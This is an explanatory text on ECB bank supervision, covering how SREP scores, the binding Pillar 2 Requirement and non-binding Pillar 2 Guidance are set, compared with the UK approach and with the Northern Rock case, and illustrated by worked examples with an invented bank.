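Bentzien (2026), in *EZB*, reported for Dow Jones that non-financial risks were the main reason scores changed for 2026, and that 92% of banks had shortcomings in cybersecurity, in managing outside suppliers or in controlling their computer systems. The shares of better and worse scores come from Il Giornale's *Bce, promosse le banche Ue. Le italiane in prima fila* (2026), as does the comparison behind the last row, that the 78 banks were 22 fewer than in 2025.

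The number of measures fell much faster than the number of banks receiving them. Becker (2026), in *EZB*, reported for Reuters that the ECB had issued about 50% fewer new measures than a year earlier. If the number of banks fell by 22%, each bank that received measures got over a third fewer on average. A third of the new measures concerned credit risk, 24% governance and 12% operational risk. The faults behind them included poor handling of bad loans, ineffective boards and weak risk data.

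Supervisors had decided to issue fewer measures, so the fall by half does not mean that banks had half as many problems. The average score did not improve, and 92% of banks had shortcomings in technology and suppliers. The number of measures is therefore a poor guide to how banks are doing, at least across the years of the reform.

### Why most scores stay the same

According to the ECB, no bank's score changed by more than one grade between 2024 and 2025, and 93% of banks at 2- stayed there. Weak banks' scores changed most, with 71% of those at 3- rising to 3 and 38% of those at 3 rising to 3+. Some stronger banks slipped, with 20% of those at 2 falling to 2-. Some of these groups contain only a handful of banks, so one or two banks can change the percentages a lot.

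In 2026 the share of banks with an unchanged score rose by eleven percentage points, and the share with a better score fell by the same amount. This may be partly because many of the weakest banks had already improved their scores the year before.

Banks change slowly. Most of a bank's loans this year are loans it had last year, and its managers and computer systems are usually much the same. If a supervisor's scores changed sharply from year to year, the changes would therefore mostly be noise.

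The way the ECB calculates scores also hides some changes. An indicator can get much worse without crossing a threshold, and averaging dilutes a change in any one component. If the invented bank's market risk score went from 1 to 2, its average for risks to capital would rise by only 0.1. In 2025, better overall scores usually came with improvements in several elements at once, while worse ones typically followed a decline in a single element. It seems that one serious problem can worsen a bank's score, but fixing one problem is rarely enough to improve it.

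A third, less reassuring possibility is that under the multi-year approach, a score sometimes stays the same because nobody looked at the module again. A team that has not examined a module this year has little new evidence about it, and any team that departs from the automatic score has to justify doing so. The rise from 75% to 86% fits this explanation, but it fits the others too. One could test this by comparing how often scores change for modules that supervisors examined that year and for those they left until later.

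Outsiders can't make that comparison, or check whether poor scores come before trouble, because they don't see individual banks' scores. The ECB even merged two groups of lenders in its published results to protect confidentiality. The average is also the supervisors' own opinion of the banks, so an improvement from 2.6 to 2.5 may mean that banks became safer, but it is not independent evidence that supervision made them safer.

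A bank's overall score seldom changes, so it gives managers little incentive to fix a single weakness. A bank might spend two years rebuilding its risk data and still get the same score. Most of the pressure to do such work has to come from what the ECB writes in its decision, including how much extra capital it requires.

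## How the review becomes a binding capital requirement

The Pillar 2 Requirement (P2R) is the extra capital that the ECB orders a particular bank to hold on top of the Pillar 1 minimum. Like the minimum, it is legally binding and set as a percentage of RWA. The ECB can use it to put pressure on a bank whose overall score has not changed.

### What the law allows

The legal basis is Article 104a of the Capital Requirements Directive, which took effect at the start of 2021. Under this article a supervisor has to impose extra capital when it finds any of several problems at a bank. The main ones are:

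- The bank has risks that the Pillar 1 formulas leave out or underestimate.
- The bank's ICAAP or governance breaks the rules, and other measures are unlikely to put this right in reasonable time.
- The bank calculates risk weights with its own models, and faults in them would probably leave it short of capital.
- The bank repeatedly fails to hold enough capital to follow its Pillar 2 Guidance, which the next section covers.

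A catch-all clause covers other situations at a bank that seriously worry the supervisor. For risks that the formulas miss, the supervisor decides how much capital would be adequate and subtracts the Pillar 1 requirement. It must take its review of the ICAAP into account and give the bank its reasons in writing.

The P2R can cover only the bank's own risks. Supervisors can't use it to curb excessive lending across a whole country, because national authorities have separate buffers for that. Supervisors can, however, count the effect of a property slump on a bank that has lent heavily to developers.

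At least three-quarters of the P2R must be Tier 1 capital, and at least three-quarters of that must be CET1, so the minimum CET1 share is 56.25%. The ECB can ask for a larger share if the bank's circumstances justify it. Buch says that the new rule on composition cut the CET1 part from an average of 1.8% of RWA before 2021 to 1.0%, and that the P2R has otherwise stayed broadly stable. The biggest change in recent years therefore came from lawmakers, not from supervisors' assessments of banks' risk.

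Because the P2R is a percentage of RWA, the capital it requires can also rise when a bank's loans have not changed. If the new floor under banks' own models raises a bank's RWA from €50 billion to €55 billion, a P2R of 2.25% grows from €1,125 million to about €1,238 million. If part of the P2R already covers weak models, the bank would then hold capital twice for the same weakness. According to Deloitte's *Unpicking the ECB's new methodology for setting Pillar 2 Requirements*, the EBA thinks supervisors should offset such increases by reducing their add-ons for weak models.

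### The four steps that the ECB used until 2025

Buch describes the old method in four steps. The bank's overall score gave a starting figure for the P2R. The supervisory team then divided that figure among the bank's risks, using information from the ICAAP. It checked the result against similar banks and its own judgement, then added the parts up again.

The invented bank from the section on the ICAAP has RWA of €50 billion. Suppose that its overall score is 3+ and that this score leads to a starting figure of 2.25%, or €1,125 million. (The link between score and figure is invented.) The bank's own assessment put the risks that Pillar 1 leaves out at €1,400 million. The simplest way to use the ICAAP is to divide the starting figure in the same proportions:

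| Risk | Bank's own figure (€m) | Starting figure, divided (€m) | After the team's check (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 500 | 402 | 450 |
| Interest rate, banking book | 600 | 482 | 482 |
| Business | 200 | 161 | 113 |
| Pension | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 1,400 | 1,125 | 1,125 |

In the last column, the team has found that similar banks hold more capital against property lending and that the bank's new business plan is more cautious than the old one. The resulting changes cancel out here, but in other cases they might not.

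The bank's figures affect how the team divides the total but not its initial size. If the bank had reported twice as much for every risk, the proportions and the result would have been the same. Real teams had more information than in this example and more freedom in using it. Still, the method combined a total based on the supervisors' score with a breakdown largely from the bank, and there was no particular reason for the two to be consistent. Deloitte says that the second step relied heavily on what banks had submitted, and that the third step existed to challenge it.

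### The method that takes effect in 2027

The ECB tested a revised method internally in 2025 and first used it in the 2026 review. The resulting requirements apply from 1 January 2027. Deloitte describes three steps, in which the team scores the bank's risks, sets an amount of capital for each relevant risk, and then considers the bank as a whole, in case its risks are worse together than they look separately.

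A bank's internal capital adequacy assessment process (ICAAP) no longer feeds directly into its Pillar 2 requirement (P2R). Its quality still influences the bank's scores for business model, governance and risk management, so a poor ICAAP can raise the requirement indirectly.

The new calculation for the invented bank might look like this. The four risk scores come from the previous section's scoring example, and the amounts are again invented.

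| Area | Score | Capital (% of RWA) | Capital (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business model | 2 | 0.30 | 150 |
| Governance and risk management | 3 | 0.40 | 200 |
| Credit, including concentration | 3 | 0.75 | 375 |
| Market | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Operational | 3 | 0.35 | 175 |
| Interest rate, banking book | 2 | 0.45 | 225 |
| Total | | 2.25 | 1,125 |

Suppose inspectors find serious faults in how the bank manages interest-rate risk, and the team raises that score to 3 and the amount for that risk to 0.65%. The P2R rises to 2.45%, even if the bank's overall score stays at 3+. Under the old method the starting figure would not have moved, and any increase would have depended on the team's check. In the same way, a bank that fixes one weakness can now hope for a reduction, which it could rarely get when the starting figure depended on the overall score.

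Buch cites long-standing weaknesses in controls and governance as one reason for the change. If a bank doesn't fix them promptly and other measures have failed, the ECB can now raise the P2R more directly. An extra 0.10% for governance would require the invented bank to hold another €50 million of capital, of which €28 million has to be CET1. If shareholders expect a return seven percentage points above what the bank pays on debt, the CET1 part costs it about €2 million a year. A new risk-data system could easily cost ten times as much. A bank that considered only the cost of capital might put off the repair, so the ECB still needs its power to order one.

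Deloitte also notes that a bank with old faults in its risk data might be penalised twice, through periodic fines and a higher P2R. It adds that banks may find their future requirements harder to predict, since the breakdown no longer starts from their own numbers. That depends on how much detail supervisors give them about each risk.

The new method leaves a lot to supervisors' judgement, including the scores, the amounts and the final look at the whole bank. A separate unit inside the ECB compares the teams' results so that similar banks get similar treatment.

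### The binding line for one bank

The P2R sits between the Pillar 1 minimum and the buffers. Suppose that the invented bank has a P2R of 2.25% and buffers of 4.0%, made up of the 2.5% conservation buffer and 1.5% of other buffers that national authorities have set. It then has to meet three ratios at once:

| % of RWA | CET1 | Tier 1 | Total capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar 1 minimum | 4.50 | 6.00 | 8.00 |
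| P2R | 1.27 | 1.69 | 2.25 |
| Buffers | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Binding line | 9.77 | 11.69 | 14.25 |
| Binding line in €bn | 4.88 | 5.84 | 7.13 |

The bank has €5.5 billion of CET1, or 11% of RWA, which is €0.62 billion above its CET1 line. But if it had no other Tier 1 capital, it would fall €0.34 billion short of its Tier 1 line. A bank that has not issued enough of the other, cheaper capital instruments has to fill the gap with CET1, so it can hit a limit even when its CET1 ratio looks comfortable.

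La Banque Postale, the French post office's bank, has requirements close to those in this example. *Notification SREP 2026* (2026), the bank's press release as carried by 24matins, gives a P2R of 2.25% for 2027, of which 1.266 percentage points must be CET1. Its buffers are slightly lower than the invented bank's, at about 3.7%, and its total CET1 requirement is 9.501%.

### What happens below the line

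A bank that falls below 9.77% has not broken its minimum requirement, but it has started to use its buffers, and the law then limits what it may pay out. The limit covers dividends, share buybacks, new bonuses and the interest on certain Tier 1 instruments. The law divides the buffers into four equal bands, and the permitted share of profit shrinks from one band to the next. Since the invented bank's buffers are 4.0%, each band is one percentage point wide:

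| CET1 ratio | Largest share of profit the bank may pay out |
|---|---|
| 9.77% or more | No automatic limit |
| 8.77% to 9.77% | 60% |
| 7.77% to 8.77% | 40% |
| 6.77% to 7.77% | 20% |
| 5.77% to 6.77% | None |

The limit is a share of the profit that the bank has not yet added to its capital. In the adverse scenario from its capital plan, the bank's ratio fell to 8.5%. If it then earned €300 million, it could pay out at most €120 million in total to shareholders, staff and the holders of those Tier 1 instruments. Within a few days, it would also have to send its supervisor a plan for rebuilding its capital.

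If the bank's CET1 ratio falls below 5.77% (4.5% plus the CET1 part of the P2R), the bank breaches the requirement itself. The ECB can then demand immediate action and, in a severe enough case, withdraw the bank's licence.

A higher P2R raises all these thresholds because the buffers are added on top of it. Investors watch the highest threshold closely because the bank's payments to them are restricted if its capital falls below it. Banks publish this threshold as the maximum distributable amount (MDA) trigger.

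### ABN AMRO's mortgages

In 2025 the ECB raised the Pillar 2 requirement (P2R) of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO from 2.25% to 2.60% for 2026. ABN AMRO said the increase mainly covered its interest-only mortgages. These borrowers pay only interest for decades and repay the whole loan at the end, often by selling the house or taking out a new loan.

A formula might underestimate this risk because monthly payments are low, so few borrowers default before the loan falls due and the bank's records look good. The danger comes when the loan falls due, perhaps after the borrower has retired on a smaller income. If many loans fall due within a few years of each other while house prices are low, the bank could lose far more than its past figures suggest.

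Of the 0.35-point increase, 0.20 points had to be CET1. This brought ABN AMRO's line to about 11.5%, made up of 4.5% for Pillar 1, 1.46% for the P2R, 2.5% for the conservation buffer, 1.25% for the bank's importance to the Dutch financial system, and 1.74% for the countercyclical buffer, which authorities raise when lending is booming. The bank already had a CET1 ratio of 14.8%, so the decision didn't force it to raise new capital or cut its dividend, but it did reduce the bank's room above the line from about 3.5 points to 3.3.

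In this case the P2R worked as the law intends. The supervisor identified a risk, put a figure on it and made the figure binding. The case doesn't show that ABN AMRO lends differently as a result, and measuring the effect of add-ons on lending would take evidence from many banks.

### Add-ons for particular problems

Some parts of the P2R have their own rules, including the part for *leveraged finance*, which is lending to companies that already have a lot of debt, often because a private-equity firm borrowed money to buy them. Such companies are the first to struggle when interest rates rise or sales fall. The ECB wants banks to set limits on this lending and stick to them. According to its 2025 results, it judged that six banks had made too little progress and gave them add-ons for 2026 of 10 to 20 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), with an average of 16. For the invented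 bank, 16 basis points would be €80 million.

Another add-on covers old bad loans. The ECB expects banks to set aside more money the longer a borrower has failed to pay, and if a bank sets aside less than expected, the shortfall goes into its P2R. Nine banks had this add-on for 2026, and it ranged from 3 to 18 basis points.

This add-on is calculated almost mechanically, and the bank can eliminate it by covering its shortfall in provisions. Suppose the ECB expects €400 million of provisions against the invented bank's old bad loans and the bank has made only €340 million. The €60 million shortfall is 12 basis points of RWA. The bank can increase its provisions as far as accounting rules allow and voluntarily deduct any remainder from its CET1. Ignoring tax, this reduces its CET1 by €60 million. If it does nothing and the add-on has the usual composition, its CET1 requirement rises by only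 €34 million, so on these figures leaving the shortfall uses up less CET1. The ECB can remove this advantage by requiring the add-on to consist entirely of CET1, as it did for some banks with large, persistent shortfalls.

A third set of add-ons applies to the leverage ratio, which is Tier 1 capital as a share of the bank's total exposure. The minimum is 3%. For 2026 the ECB added 10 to 30 basis points at 14 banks, but this had little effect because the risk-weighted requirement is usually larger in euros. The invented bank might have €150 billion of total exposure, since RWA in the euro area is about a third of assets. A leverage requirement of 3.16% would then be €4.74 billion of Tier 1, well below the €5.84 billion the bank needs to meet its risk-weighted requirement. Becker reports that 14 banks again have a binding leverage add-on for 2027.

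### Averages for 2026 and 2027

For 2026, the average P2R was about 2.1% of RWA in total capital, and the median was about 2.25%. The average gives more weight to large banks, so it seems large banks tend to have somewhat lower requirements than small ones. Half of all banks had a CET1 part between 1.1% and 1.4%, the narrowest spread in recent years. For a bank with €50 billion of RWA, the two ends of that range differ by €150 million of CET1.

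Published averages for the CET1 part in 2026 differ slightly. In November 2025 the ECB put the average at 1.2%. A year later Libnanews (2026) reported that it would rise from 1.1% in 2026 to 1.2% in 2027, and newmoney's *ΕΚΤ* gave the same two figures. The ECB's earlier figure fits the total, because 56.25% of 2.1% is 1.18%. To get 1.1%, the total would have to be slightly below 2.05%. Most likely, the ECB recalculated the 2026 average a year later with newer RWA and a slightly different group of banks, and a figure near 1.15% then rounded down instead of up. If so, the average rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point, or not at all.

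| CET1, % of RWA | 2026, as published in 2025 | 2026, as reported in 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar 1 minimum | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| P2R, CET1 part | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Buffers (the remainder) | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Pillar 2 Guidance | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Total | 11.2 | 11.2 | 11.3 |

The total, 11.2% for 2026 and 11.3% for 2027, is an average across very different banks, and 1.1 points of it are non-binding guidance. The average binding requirement for 2027 is about 10.2%. The press often misdescribes the total. Retail Banker International's *ECB reduces capital requirements* called the 2026 figure a minimum ratio, and Bentzien placed the 2027 figure under Pillar 1. Euro-area banks' average CET1 ratio was 16.1% in mid-2025, so most of them have plenty of room above the binding requirement.

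The new method has therefore hardly moved the average in its first year, as Buch had predicted. Individual banks may have seen larger changes. Groupe BPCE (2026), a large French banking group, announced that its CET1 line would fall to 10.49% in 2027, including 1.61% for P2R. Deutsche Bank and Commerzbank also reported lower requirements, according to AWP's *EZB sieht Banken robust trotz Krisen und spricht Warnung aus*. The headline figures don't show whether these changes come from the method, the banks' risks or the buffers.

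### The British alternative

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, calls its binding add-on Pillar 2A. Like the euro area's add-on, it covers what the Pillar 1 formulas miss, but the PRA calculates it by applying a published method to each main type of risk, including credit, operational, market and pension risk, and adding up the results. Scores affect the total less directly than in the euro area. Deloitte notes that the ECB could have adopted this approach after the outside experts' 2023 report but decided against it.

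The PRA publishes its method for concentration risk. It uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each borrower's share of the loans. For 1,000 equal loans to unconnected borrowers, the index is 1,000 × 0.001², or 0.001. For the same amount split equally among ten property developers, it is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1, a hundred times higher. The PRA links values of the index to ranges of extra capital, so a bank can estimate its add-on in advance and dispute the data if it disagrees.

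In May 2026 the PRA finished the first phase of a revision, most of which takes effect on 1 January 2027, along with the British version of the latest Basel rules. Reg Monitoring's *PS15/26*, a machine-written summary with a disclaimer that it may contain errors, lists new standard calculations for lending to governments and central banks, and for retail credit that a bank can cancel at any time, such as the unused part of a credit-card limit. The PRA is also dropping a method that compared the standard risk weights with a benchmark from banks' own models.

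The PRA made two concessions after banks commented on its draft, according to PillarIQ's *PS15/26*. It left small and medium-sized businesses out of the new calculation for cancellable credit and gave banks more freedom in using scenarios to assess their particular credit risks. A deeper review of the individual methods is due to follow, with a consultation in 2027.

Published formulas are more predictable than supervisors' judgement and outsiders can check them, but banks can work around them more easily. A bank just below a threshold in the concentration index can stay there by making many small loans to firms that all depend on the same shopping centre, at least until a supervisor looks at the loans. Formulas are also poor at capturing weak boards and poor controls. The PRA handles these separately by increasing the buffer it expects a badly run bank to hold above its binding requirement.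 In the euro area, the same faults can raise the P2R, and with it the capital level below which the law starts to limit dividends.

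## Non-binding guidance and how it works in practice

The Pillar 2 Guidance (P2G) comes on top of a bank's binding requirements and should let the bank absorb the losses of a severe recession while still meeting them. It consists entirely of CET1. A bank that holds less breaks no rule, but the ECB will expect an explanation.

### From a stress test to a figure

The P2G starts from a stress test in which supervisors apply the same scenario to many banks, whereas in the ICAAP each bank chooses scenarios that fit its own weaknesses. According to the ECB's *Frequently asked questions on the 2025 stress test of euro area banks* (2025), the latest test covered 96 banks. The adverse scenario ran for three years and combined geopolitical tension, higher tariffs and volatile markets. The banks projected their own losses, and supervisors challenged the projections, sometimes by visiting the bank.

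The banks had to assume that their balance sheets would stay the same throughout, so none could improve its result by promising to sell loans or issue shares in the middle of the crisis. This makes the results comparable, but it leaves out what banks do in real recessions. If they all cut lending at once, they make the recession worse for each other.

The invented bank starts with €5.5 billion of CET1 and €50 billion of RWA. In this scenario it loses €1.4 billion, and its RWA rises to €53 billion because its remaining loans become riskier. Its CET1 ratio falls 3.3 percentage points, from 11% to 7.7%. Supervisors use the largest fall at any point in the three years, so a later recovery does not reduce the figure.

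The ECB then places the bank in one of four buckets according to the size of the fall, each with a range of possible guidance. The lowest appears to run from 0% to 1% of RWA, the range given for the French bank BNP Paribas in *ECB sets 2025 SREP capital bars*, a machine-written summary from Particle News. Another runs from 0.5% to 2%. When the ECB introduced the method, it did not expect to give any bank more than 4.5%, according to *Capital* (2021), an article in its supervision newsletter. The ranges overlap so that a slightly larger fall does not cause a sudden jump in guidance.

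If a fall of 3.3 points puts the invented bank in the 0.5% to 2% bucket (the thresholds here are invented), its guidance could be between €250 million and €1 billion. Its supervisory team chooses a figure after looking at the bank's particular risks, and can go outside the range in exceptional cases. Here it chooses 1.1%, or €550 million.

*Risk.net*'s *EU banks get first taste of new stress test-driven buffer regime* reported that when the ECB first used the buckets in 2021, over half of the 50 banks tested fell into the range from 0.5% to 2%, and three fell into the top bucket. Central Banking's *ECB’s stress capital buffer still a ‘black box’* reported banks' complaints that the choice within the range gave supervisors too much discretion. They had a point, since two banks of the invented bank's size with identical stress results could receive guidance that differed by €750 million. The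 case for discretion is that no single scenario tests every bank where it is weakest, and a trade war scenario, for example, is a poor test of a bank that lends mostly to local hotels.

Under the EBA's guidelines, supervisors may choose not to set guidance if the stress test suggests that the bank would still meet its Pillar 1 minimum and P2R. The invented bank would qualify on CET1, because its ratio under stress is 7.7%, well above the 5.77% it needs. The ECB's buckets are stricter, as the range for this bank starts at 0.5%.

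The stress test has no pass mark, but a bank's poor performance in it can still affect its binding requirement, the P2R. The ECB scores how promptly and accurately each bank supplies its data, and uses the score in the governance part of the SREP, which helps determine the P2R. For banks outside the test, supervisors base the guidance on their own forward-looking assessment of the risks.

### Why the average fell

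Average guidance fell from 1.3% of RWA for 2025 to 1.1% for 2026. For the invented bank, a cut of that size would free €100 million of capital. The ECB thinks banks' high profits in 2024 may explain the fall. The 2025 test projected larger losses from loans, markets and operational failures, but the profits covered most of them, so capital ratios fell less.

The guidance can fall just when projected losses rise. Part of banks' profits came from interest rates that have since fallen. A bank that enters a real recession after two poor years would have a thinner cushion than the test assumed, and supervisors would have set its guidance in better times.

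The average guidance for 2027 is still 1.1%, as newmoney reported. The ECB's 2026 stress test was a reverse stress test on geopolitical risk. A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes results of 2026 geopolitical risk reverse stress test* explains that the results could affect the P2R but would not change the guidance. The guidance for 2027 therefore still depends largely on banks' condition at the end of 2024.

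### Why the ECB separated guidance from the requirement

Before 2016 the ECB gave each bank a single Pillar 2 figure that covered both its ordinary risks and a possible stress. Investors feared that a bank falling short of this figure would have to stop paying dividends and the interest on its Additional Tier 1 bonds, which are debt that counts as Tier 1 capital. Banks never make up missed interest on these bonds, so bondholders care a great deal about the capital level below which payments must stop.

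In 2016 the ECB split its Pillar 2 capital figure into a binding requirement and non-binding guidance. According to GlobalCapital's *Enria is right — P2G has been in the dark for too long*, only a breach of the requirement would lead to payout limits, while a shortfall against the guidance would let supervisors choose measures suited to the particular bank.

EU lawmakers wrote the split between binding requirements and guidance into the Capital Requirements Directive in 2019, as Article 104b. The supervisor uses stress tests, among other things, to review the level of capital the bank has set for itself, and tells the bank how much more it should hold. A bank can't count the same capital towards both its guidance and its binding requirements. If it misses only the guidance, the automatic payout limits do not apply.

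For the invented bank, the guidance of 1.1% comes on top of the binding line of 9.77%:

| CET1 ratio | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10.87% or more | The bank meets its requirements and its guidance |
| 9.77% to 10.87% | No breach and no automatic payout limit, but the bank has to explain itself to its supervisors |
| 5.77% to 9.77% | The law limits what the bank may pay out |
| Below 5.77% | The bank breaches its binding requirement |

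At 11% the bank is only about €70 million above its guidance. If a bad year costs it €400 million, its ratio drops to 10.2%, but it has broken no rule and may still pay a dividend. Its supervisors will ask what caused the loss and how the bank plans to get back to 10.87%, which would take about €330 million. If the ECB had kept a single binding figure, the bank would be in the first band below that figure and could pay out at most 60% of its profit.

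Guidance is voluntary in any one year, but under Article 104a, repeated shortfalls are one of the grounds for a higher P2R. If the ECB turned the whole 1.1% into P2R with the usual composition, 0.62 points of it would have to be CET1. The binding line would rise to about 10.4%, and the bank at 10.2% would face payout limits.

Guidance is also easier to relax. During the pandemic the ECB let banks operate below both their guidance and their buffers until at least the end of 2022, so that they could absorb losses and keep lending. This fully relaxed the guidance but only partly relaxed the buffers, because the ECB could hold back its own measures but could not suspend the legal limits on payouts.

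### Whether banks treat guidance as binding

There is little public evidence of how non-binding guidance works in practice, and most of it is indirect. Some comes from the language banks use. Artea bankas (2025), a Lithuanian bank, announced a "non-binding Pillar 2 guidance (P2G) requirement" of 1.75% and added that the ECB recommended including it in the bank's capital planning. A bank that plans its capital around the figure every year treats it much like a requirement, even if it knows the legal difference.

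Most banks hold so much capital that they would meet their guidance whether or not they cared about it, so their capital levels don't show whether the guidance influences them. A better test would compare banks just below their guidance with banks just above it, to see whether the first group cut dividends or lending. Researchers outside the ECB can't easily do this because most banks don't publish their guidance.

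Shortly before he moved from chairing the EBA to chairing the ECB's supervisory board, Andrea Enria proposed that supervisors publish each bank's P2R and P2G together with the stress test results. Investors would then learn at the same time how a bank had done and how much capital its supervisor wanted it to hold. GlobalCapital agreed, arguing that investors know the guidance exists and that keeping it secret only makes them guess.

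Some banks now voluntarily disclose the figure or their bucket. Investors can also make a fair guess for the largest banks, because the EBA publishes their individual stress results and the ECB has explained how the buckets work. But the guess can be far off when a bucket's range is 1.5 percentage points wide.

Disclosing the guidance can make it work more like a requirement, even though it remains legally non-binding. Once investors know that a bank's guidance takes its expected capital ratio to 10.87%, they can see that a ratio of 10.2% falls short. The bank may then have to pay more to borrow, and its managers may protect the ratio by lending less in a recession, which is when the ECB would want them to use the capital. Secrecy leaves banks freer to use it, but investors and researchers can't see the guidance.

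### When expectations harden into rules

Most of the ECB's non-binding demands don't set a number. They appear in guides, such as the one on the ICAAP, and in letters and reports. In June 2026 the ECB tried to settle what these documents mean for a bank that does things differently. In *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision*, Frank Elderson (2026), vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, wrote that departing from a guide "should not, in itself, trigger supervisory reaction". He said worried supervisors should discuss the underlying risk and explain how their view relates to the law and to that bank's circumstances.

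Elderson (2025) had already set out the formal position in *Making supervision simpler*, which sorts the contents of the guides by their wording. "Must" and "shall" refer to obligations in EU or national law, "the ECB expects" introduces an expectation, and "recommends" or "considers good practice" points to something that has worked at other banks. Elderson denied that the ECB enforces its expectations, arguing that it acts only when a bank has not dealt with a risk and designs the measure for that bank.

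In practice, banks find it hard to distinguish non-binding guidance from binding rules. The team that reads a bank's reasons for ignoring a guide also scores its governance and helps to set its Pillar 2 requirement (P2R). PwC Legal thinks the accumulated documents may have worked as an additional layer of "quasi-rules" that no legislator had adopted. A bank can challenge a decision in court, and banks had brought 111 cases against the ECB by October 2025. Judges had decided 88 of them and sided with the ECB in almost 80%. But a bank that quietly follows an expectation it disagrees with never receives a decision to challenge. Voluntary codes for AI developers could become binding in practice in the same way.

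Expectations are still useful because the law on matters such as governance is broad, and supervisors see many banks while each bank sees only itself. Elderson notes that the ECB often wrote guides because banks had asked for them. Without them, supervisors would still have views on what a sound bank looks like, but banks would learn those views only by falling short of them. Enria, in a lecture summarised by the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), argued that supervisors need ample room for judgement and should first try to persuade a bank to fix its own weaknesses, then escalate if it is unwilling or unable to do so. On this view, expectations need some pressure behind them, since a bank could otherwise agree and do nothing.

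The clarification could change how supervisors argue. In the invented bank's ICAAP, capital of €5.1 billion covered the risks after the 15% diversification benefit, but not the full €5.2 billion before it. Suppose the bank stops reporting the full figure, contrary to the ICAAP guide. A supervisor who only cites the guide is treating it as a rule. Under the 2026 approach, the supervisor should say that the bank would be €0.1 billion short if its losses all came at once, and ask how it would cope. The bank might have a good answer, such as a capital increase already agreed with its owners.

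The ECB consulted on a guide to governance and risk culture in 2024 and received more than 1,000 comments. It now plans to publish a report on good practices instead of the guide, in early 2027. The ECB is also training its supervisors in how to use guides, which Elderson expects to take years.

Banks will still need to give reasons for departing from guidance. PwC Legal warns that calling guidance non-binding "will not, on its own, answer a prudential concern". It advises a bank that departs from a guide to record the legal requirement and its purpose, what the bank does instead, the evidence that this works, and who approved it. For a small bank, keeping this record may cost more than following the guide, even if the guide doesn't suit its business.

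## Whether banks' assessments became standard paperwork

A bank that finds it easier to follow a guide than to explain a different approach will tend to write the assessment the guide describes. If most banks do this, their ICAAPs stop being their own view of their risks and instead repeat supervisors' expectations. The evidence on whether this has happened starts with one British bank in 2007, whose supervisor asked too few questions. Later evidence comes from supervisors' close reading of large euro-area banks' ICAAPs.

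### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a British mortgage bank that relied heavily on wholesale funding, meaning that it borrowed from professional investors rather than from savers. In August 2007 that funding became hard to get. On 14 September savers formed long queues outside some of its branches to withdraw their money. It was the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times, and the government had to guarantee the deposits to stop it.

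Eleven weeks earlier, on 29 June, the bank's supervisor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), had approved the bank's application for a "Basel II waiver", according to a bank announcement quoted in the blog post *Northern Rock interesting angle* (2007). The waiver allowed the bank to calculate its risk weights with its own models, and its Pillar 2 requirement also moved to the new rules.

The waiver could greatly reduce the capital a mortgage lender needed. The 1988 accord gave ordinary mortgages a risk weight of 50%, so a lender with £10 billion of them needed at least £400 million of capital. If its own models put the weight at 15% (an invented figure), the minimum would fall to £120 million, ignoring the transitional limits that slowed such reductions. The loans would be the same, and investors would be just as likely to stop funding them.

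That summer Northern Rock raised its dividend by 30% and planned to buy back shares, according to The Irish Times' *Northern Rock ups dividend 30%* (2007). Dividends and buybacks reduce a bank's capital, so a lower capital requirement makes them easier to afford. But half-year profits had also risen by 27%, so the timing doesn't prove that the waiver was the reason.

The FSA had not been watching Northern Rock closely. Eighteen months before the run, one of its review panels chose the lightest supervisory regime for the bank and lengthened the gap between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*. Property Week, citing The Times, reported that the bank had broken capital rules six months before it collapsed and had not told its shareholders. If so, the breach came around the time the bank was reporting a capital ratio of 9.74%, and about three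 months before the FSA approved its models.

After the run, the FSA had its internal auditors review how it had supervised the bank since January 2005. Moore (2008), in *The blame game*, described their findings as a catalogue of basic errors. The FSA accepted the auditors' conclusions and admitted that its supervision had lacked the intensity and rigour to challenge the bank's board on risk management and how well it understood the bank's business model.

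*FSA under fire over Northern Rock* reports that the FSA's chairman, Sir Callum McCarthy, told parliament's Treasury Committee it had been "nearly impossible" to predict the consequences of the credit crunch, but conceded that there had been a gap in the FSA's stress tests. The committee's *Fifth Report*, published in January 2008, put most of the blame on Northern Rock's directors and their "reckless business model", but also concluded that the FSA had "systematically failed in its regulatory duty".

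The auditors' findings carry more weight than the committee's because the FSA had good reason to want milder ones. Still, Northern Rock is one bank, and people studied its supervision because it failed. The case is weak evidence on whether ICAAPs had become paperwork, since British banks had only just started to write them. It does show that a supervisor can approve a bank's calculations without testing the business behind them, since models of how many borrowers will default do not measure whether investors will keep lending to the bank.

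The FSA's board kept its approach of setting broad principles and judging outcomes. In a press notice that Mondo Visione carried as *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*, it repeated that firms' boards and managers carry the primary responsibility. The first principle of Pillar 2 is based on the same view.

### What the ECB found in 37 banks' documents

In April 2019 the large euro-area banks submitted their ICAAP documents, a few months after supervisors began using the ECB's new guide to assess them. The ECB studied 37 of these banks in detail. The sample covered every country in the Single Supervisory Mechanism and all of its globally important banks. Assessors from the ECB and the national authorities answered a questionnaire about each bank, and the team that supervised the bank then checked the facts.

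The assessors took the documents at face value. They could not tell if a bank didn't do what it had written, or did something sensible without writing it down. For many topics they distinguished between banks that had "elaborated" and banks that had only "mentioned" the topic, for example with a key word or by copying a phrase from the ECB's guide. They did not judge whether the longer explanations were convincing.

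The table lists some of the results and the kind of evidence behind each. The last two rows come from separate reviews that supervisors carried out in 2019.

| Finding | Result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All board members signed the capital adequacy statement | 1 bank in 3 | Count |
| The statement explained the main weaknesses of the ICAAP | 14 of 37 banks | Assessors' reading |
| The bank explained how it used economic capital to price products | 6 of 37 banks | Assessors' reading |
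| The risk template arrived on time and without obvious errors | 64% of templates | Simple checks on the data |
| Average largest fall in the CET1 ratio in banks' own scenarios | 3.3 percentage points | Calculation from banks' figures |
| Supervisors rated risk data and computer systems weak or inadequate | 69% of banks | Supervisors' scores |
| Supervisors found material faults in a bank's risk calculations | Half of those examined | Supervisors' judgement |

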